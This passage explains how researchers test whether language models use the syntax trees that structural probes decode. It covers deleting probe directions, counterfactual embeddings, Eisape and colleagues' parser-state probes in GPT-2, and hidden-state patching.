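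Elazar and colleagues compared the damage from deleting a probe's directions with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions. This comparison shows whether losing that many dimensions is harmful in itself, but it isn't a strict test of whether the probe's directions overlap with other signals, such as the one for plurals. In a hidden state of 768 numbers, deleting a random direction removes only about 1/768 of the plural signal on average. Deleting a direction that a probe has learned from real sentences will often remove far more, because subjects, verbs and number markings occur together in those sentences.

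### Altering syntax

Changing the encoded tree allows a more specific prediction than deleting it. In "They filmed tourists with ___", the missing word might be "cameras" if the "with" phrase modifies "filmed" and "backpacks" if it modifies "tourists". Researchers can adjust the hidden states in small steps until the structural probe decodes the other tree, then let the model continue from the adjusted states. If the model uses the encoded tree, the word that fits the new tree should become more likely relative to the other.

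Tucker and colleagues called such adjusted states counterfactual embeddings in 2021. Agarwal and colleagues reported that the changes could affect a model's behaviour in predictable ways, but that the effects were not robust across models or probes. If two probes both recover the tree but only one finds directions that matter for the predictions, decoding the tree is not enough to identify the part of the state that the model uses.

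Each step of the adjustment changes $h$ only along directions in the row space of $B$, because the rest of the hidden state has no effect on the probe's error. This keeps the change small, but it also alters anything else stored along those directions. The adjusted state may also be unlike any that the later layers received in training. One way to check for such damage is to move the state equally far towards each of the two trees. Damage would tend to make predictions worse in both cases, but if the model uses the tree, "cameras" should become more likely in one case and "backpacks" in the other.

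Eisape and colleagues adapted this approach to next-token models in 2022. GPT-2 has no complete tree to encode in the middle of a sentence, so they used probes to look for the state of a left-to-right parser, which records the links made so far and the words that still need one. After "When the dog scratched the vet", the vet may be the object of "scratched" or the subject of a new clause. A comma would fit the first reading, and a verb such as "ran" would fit the second. Eisape and colleagues found that their probes could predict which reading GPT-2 preferred for ambiguous beginnings like this, and that using the probes to alter the hidden states could steer the model's next-word predictions.

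This is stronger evidence than any attachment score that a language model's predictions depend on something like a partial parse. But the edited directions may encode expectations about the next word directly. "A verb is coming" and "the vet is the subject of a new clause" are true together in almost every sentence, so a probe trained to detect one will partly detect the other. Testing predictions several words later, where the two no longer coincide, would help to distinguish them.

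A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because the model may store the same link in a second form that the probe misses and use that copy after the edit.

Copying a hidden state from another sentence avoids one of these problems, because the model itself produces the copied state. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses this method in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, though for reasoning tasks, not syntax. Copying the whole state would transfer the other sentence's words and meaning along with its tree. To come closer to changing the tree alone, one could copy only the part of the state that $B$ uses, from a sentence with the same words and a context that settles the ambiguity.
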